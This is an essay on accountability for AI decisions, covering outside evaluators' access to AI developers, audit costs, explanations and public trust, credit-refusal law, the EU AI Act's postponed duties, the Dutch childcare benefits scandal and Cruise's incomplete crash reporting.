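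Apollo Research will publish two reports under conditions quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

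Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessment team and choose which employees they talk to. These restrictions are serious, because an auditor who does not choose the sample cannot say how representative it is. But the team's right to disclose them is valuable, because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld evidence can give the conclusion less weight, whereas a reader of an ordinary company report would not know that anything was missing.

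More access does not help much if evaluators lack the time to use it. Three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI to investigate a security incident in July 2026, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they admitted that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three added that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Auditors who rely on AI summaries need to check a random sample of them against the original records.

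### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The details that make a record useful to an auditor also make it sensitive. The hospital can replace patients' names with codes, but it cannot make their readings less precise, because the model might then give a different output. Letting auditors examine the data on site reduces the risk. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that bank regulators in the United States also plan to make more use of on-site reviews, send and store less of the most sensitive material, and notify banks within 72 hours if data are compromised. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

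Trade secrets are harder to accommodate, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones an auditor needs. NDTV reports disputes over information that developers consider crucial intellectual property and evaluators consider relevant to a model's risks. Cryptography does not remove the conflict. ExpProof hides a model's weights but assumes its architecture is public, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. For a ward alert, a simple compromise is to let the auditor run the model on the supplier's premises and take away only the results.

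Storing the records for such an alert costs very little. If each takes up 5 kilobytes, a million fit on a cheap memory stick. Labour costs more, since 299 cases at 20 minutes each take about 100 hours, but a hospital can afford that once a year. Evaluating the largest language models costs far more. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic states that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund it. An evaluator who depends on the developer for money has a reason to be lenient, so the source of the funding may matter as much as the amount.

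Companies also fear that their records will be used against them in court. US law reduces this fear after transport accidents by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule might persuade suppliers of medical AI to open their records to auditors, but it should protect only the auditor's report. If it also covered the stored inputs, outputs and explanations, an injured patient could lose the best evidence of what went wrong.

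## Explanations and public trust

Most people will never see an AI system's output or read an audit of the system, but they still have to decide whether to accept a lender's refusal or use a hospital that relies on an AI alert. They can get evidence from an organisation that explains a decision affecting them, or from an auditor, court or regulator that checks the system and reports what it finds.

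These routes catch different faults. A loan applicant who reads the lender's reasons may notice a wrongly recorded income that a regulator would miss, but cannot tell whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the second route matters most for public trust. They attribute public distrust to the lack of a regulatory system that would guarantee that AI is trustworthy, and want one that is "comprehensive and visibly functioning". Documentation that outsiders can audit is central to their model. As *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) summarises it, such documentation provides signals that an AI is trustworthy, establishes what counts as a breach and lets someone exercise control. Airline passengers similarly trust maintenance without reading the logs because they expect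 an inspector to ground an unsafe aircraft.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

A visible regulator could also reassure people without checking much. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Misplaced trust mainly benefits those who want to deceive them. She therefore wants institutions to be trustworthy and to give people evidence for judging whether they are. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the aim of increasing trust misconceived.

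Her argument starts from the difference between attitudes and judgements. In a 2007 UK poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll measured general attitudes, but a patient has to judge a particular doctor on a particular matter. Someone who trusts doctors in general may still have good reason to distrust one who has treated them badly. Evidence for such judgements is harder to get than a poll result, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

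In daily life, people judge others from repeated dealings. They can't do this with a distant institution, so they need indirect evidence of its honesty, competence, reliability and motives. O'Neill thinks that audits and other systems of accountability should both provide this evidence and give institutions a reason to behave well, but many produce documents that only experts can use. Her example is the medical consent form, which can protect a hospital from liability even if the patient who signed it did not understand it.

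She also observes that decades of stricter accountability in the UK coincided with falling public trust, and suspects that unusable evidence is part of the reason. The coincidence is weak evidence, since scandals could have caused both, but her main argument does not depend on it. Patients can judge little from a hospital's announcement that independent experts have approved its alert. They could judge much more from a notice stating that the alert missed 12 of the last 100 patients who deteriorated, who counted the misses, and what the hospital changed as a result. That notice might well lower trust, but O'Neill would still count it as an improvement if the alert deserved less trust.

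### What people say and what changes their trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a 2025 UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

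People also say they want explanations. In the first round of the UK survey, published in 2023, only about one person in ten thought making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it. The question was about AI decisions in general, and people may answer differently when they have time to think about a particular decision.

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues tested this with two citizens' juries in England (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Each jury had 18 members of the public, who heard from experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. The systems were imaginary, and the more accurate ones could explain less.

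The jurors generally preferred accuracy for strokes and kidneys, but valued explanations at least as much for hiring and criminal justice. This makes sense because a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly, and doctors can later see whether the diagnosis was correct. A rejected job applicant may want to know what to improve or whether the employer was biased, and nobody will find out how well they would have done the job. However, the juries had to accept a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that does not always exist. The readable pneumonia model, for example, was about as accurate as the neural networks.

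These are all stated wishes, and studies of what changes trust give a more mixed picture. Atf and Lewis found only a weak link between explainability and trust overall. They describe a study by Cech and Wagner in Aspern Seestadt, a district of Vienna, where residents helped to design a digital tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents valued its detailed account of data sources, calculations and limitations, but this account made little difference to their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit.

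This trust was partly reasonable by O'Neill's standard, because a builder's motives are relevant evidence. However, researchers with good motives can still miscalculate. Residents also had less reason to examine the details than a refused loan applicant would, because no one loses a home or a job over a wrong carbon footprint.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2022), Grimmelikhuijsen gave people scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised the algorithm's perceived trustworthiness more than making the algorithm accessible to outsiders did. This counts against relying on audits alone to win public trust. But the cases were imaginary, and the experiment measured whether the algorithm seemed trustworthy. A persuasive but false explanation could also make it seem so.

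### The right to reasons

The law requires some explanations, whatever their effect on trust. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough under the rule. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

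European law requires more when an automated decision significantly affects someone. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Neither explained the refusal, and the score seemed to contradict it.

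An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check that these were correct, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

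CK's right to an explanation therefore does not let her verify everything herself. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

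This division of labour is sensible, since few applicants could audit a scoring model and a judge can appoint someone who can. But it can be very slow, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't necessarily avoid the duty by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

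### Two refusal letters

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three factors and accepts anyone with at least 70 points out of 100:

| Factor | Points available | Applicant's data | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 40 below 20%, 20 from 20% to 40%, 0 above 40% | 45% | 0 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 40 for none, 20 for one, 0 for more | One | 20 |
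| Time in current job | 20 for two years or more, otherwise 10 | Eight months | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **30** |

The lender could send this letter:

> We cannot offer you a loan because your credit score did not meet our internal standards. Our automated model calculates scores by giving appropriate weight to several financial and personal characteristics.

This fails in the United States because Regulation B rules out the reference to internal standards and a score. It also fails in the EU, because the applicant still does not know which data the lender used or how. Adding the model's code would not help, because the applicant could not be expected to understand it.

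A better letter would be:

> We refused your application because you scored 30 points and needed 70. Our automated system used three facts about you:
>
> - Your debt repayments take up 45% of your income (€900 out of €2,000 a month). This earned 0 of 40 points.
> - You missed one loan payment, in March 2026. This earned 20 of 40 points.
> - You have been in your current job for eight months. This earned 10 of 20 points.
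>
> You would have passed if your repayments had been below 20% of your income. You would also have passed if they had been between 20% and 40% and you had not missed a payment.
>
> We took your income figure from your application and the missed payment from your credit report. If either is wrong, or if you want a member of staff to review the decision, you can reply to this letter.

With the usual statutory notices added, this letter would satisfy the American duty to give specific reasons. It also follows the Court's suggestion by describing what would have changed the result. Most importantly, the applicant can use it to check for errors. Suppose the lender mistyped an income of €2,500 as €2,000, and the applicant has a receipt for the March payment. The repayments are then 36% of income, which earns 20 points, and the clean payment record earns 40. With the 10 points for the job, the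 total is 70 and the lender should approve the loan. Correcting only one of the errors would leave the score at 50, so the applicant has a good reason to check both.

The letter is easy to write because the model is a scorecard. But it could still be false, and the applicant would probably not find out unless someone with access to the lender's records checked it. Similarly, CK could not tell from the information she received why her good score had led to a refusal.

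### The AI Act after its postponement

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds duties that should make such checks easier, but most of them do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, standards and guidance were running late. The final text (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for many high-risk systems would have applied.

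The table shows the position in December 2026. "Listed uses" are the sensitive areas in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. "Regulated products" are those under Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

| Duty | What it involves | Listed uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and organisations keep the logs for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
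| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Right to explanation | The organisation explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Union, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, points out that it is the only right the Act gives to affected people, and that the duty falls on the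 organisation using the system. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (European Union, *Article 86, EU AI Act*, 2024).

The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. A court might allow it because the list of sensitive uses already exists, or it might decide that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. For now, someone in CK's position has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

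The hospital patient is worse off, because Article 86 probably never covers the alert if it is a medical device, and the GDPR right may not apply either, since a doctor makes the decision. The logging duty will help auditors from August 2028, but it requires hospitals to keep logs for only six months. If a family learns a year after a death that an AI was involved, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

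The duties for high-risk systems apply to those already in use before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly, so some older systems may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could install a scoring system in November 2027 and keep it largely unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that this encourages companies to put systems on the market before the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the Omnibus left the Act's core obligations intact. Both are right, but the obligations cannot protect people from a system until they apply to it.

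### Families who could not learn why

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model that the tax administration used from 2013 to give benefit claims a risk score. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials had no information about why a score was high, so they could not tell whether the reason was relevant or discriminatory.

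The families knew even less. The authorities demanded that many of them repay all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of small errors such as a missing signature. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no useful answer, and some who obtained their files found whole pages blacked out. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families and led the government to resign in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

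An explanation that listed nationality among the reasons would have given families grounds to complain, and might have alerted officials. But the model was only one of the ways the authorities selected families, and explaining it would not have changed the repayment rules. For years, the highest administrative court accepted the authorities' view that a small error could cost a family the entire benefit. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised the courts and parliament as well as the tax administration. People who rely on outside bodies to check a system therefore also need evidence that those bodies are checking it.

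### An incomplete account of a crash

An organisation can also mislead the public and its regulators by leaving something out. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

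Cruise's early public account described the other driver's role and the taxi's braking but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. The DMV obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video at their first meeting.

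Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had problems with the internet connection. It also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they were relying on the video to show it. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator over its incomplete crash reports, and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

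The DMV gave two kinds of reason for suspending the permit. It said that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise might therefore have lost the permit even if it had given a full account. But a full account would have let officials consider sooner the most important question, why the car had moved again with a person underneath it. The case also shows the value of giving more than one outside body access to the evidence. If the DMV had depended entirely on Cruise's account, it might have learned about the dragging much later.

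### Public registers of algorithms

Families in the Netherlands could not ask about a risk model because they did not know it existed. Public registers are meant to help by listing the algorithms that authorities use, along with each one's purpose and whom to contact. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022.

Registers depend on authorities filling them in. The UK government announced in February 2024 that its departments would have to publish records of their algorithms, but by January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen argue that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered only a few systems and risked becoming "ethics theater" while more harmful uses in the welfare state continued.

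There is little evidence that ordinary citizens consult registers, and no good evidence that registers raise trust. They can still be useful, because a single journalist or campaigner can act for thousands of people who never look. But a short entry seldom contains enough information to test a system. A register could have shown that Rotterdam had used a model to select welfare recipients for fraud checks, but not how the model treated different groups. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired investigated this by obtaining the model and running it on different profiles. Their *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch.

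The AI Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers who decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk must register it too. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement. The final Omnibus kept it, but EDRi explains that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. An outsider would need those reasons to challenge the classification.

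### Gaming the system

One objection to giving reasons is that people will use them to cheat. With the scorecard above, an applicant could borrow money from a relative, pay off a bank loan the day before applying and take out a similar loan a week later. On the day of the application, repayments would be below 20% of income, so the lender would approve a loan that is no safer than before.

But many applicants respond to an explanation in ways the lender should want. An applicant who permanently reduces their debts becomes more likely to repay, and one who corrects a wrong income makes the score more accurate. The lender can also make cheating harder by averaging repayments over a year. Keeping the factors secret would not necessarily prevent cheating, because brokers who submit many applications can work out what succeeds. Secrecy then mainly disadvantages applicants who cannot afford a broker.

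The objection is stronger for fraud detection, where some people are trying to avoid attention. If a tax office published the exact threshold that triggers a check, fraudsters could claim just below it. The office can still explain a decision to the person affected and give exact thresholds only to a court or regulator. Random checks can also deter people who know every rule the model uses. If someone can gain €1,000 by cheating but faces a 5% chance of a random check and a €30,000 penalty, the expected penalty is €1,500, which is more than the gain. The risk of fraud would not have justified hiding from Dutch families that nationality was a risk factor, because they could not easily have changed their nationality to deceive the tax office.

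### Making a bad system look legitimate

Another objection is that explanations can lead people to accept a system that nobody should use. *Trust in AI* (2024) describes "ethics-washing", in which companies exaggerate their ethical commitments to reassure customers and avoid regulation. An incomplete explanation can have a similar effect. If the Dutch authorities had told each family only that a signature was missing, that could have been true, and it would have made the decision look more reasonable while hiding the use of nationality. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale add that individual rights to an explanation burden people who often lack the time and expertise to use them.

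*Trust in AI* suggests that ethics-washing can backfire, because people who notice the pretence trust the company less. That offers little protection if they do not notice. A better reply is that explanations can also expose an illegitimate system, if they are true and someone can act on them. An applicant who learns that a lender counted their postcode against them can complain, and a regulator who receives 50 such complaints can investigate whether postcodes are standing in for race. But if the regulator cannot inspect the model or stop the lender from using it, the explanations may only make the refusals easier to accept.
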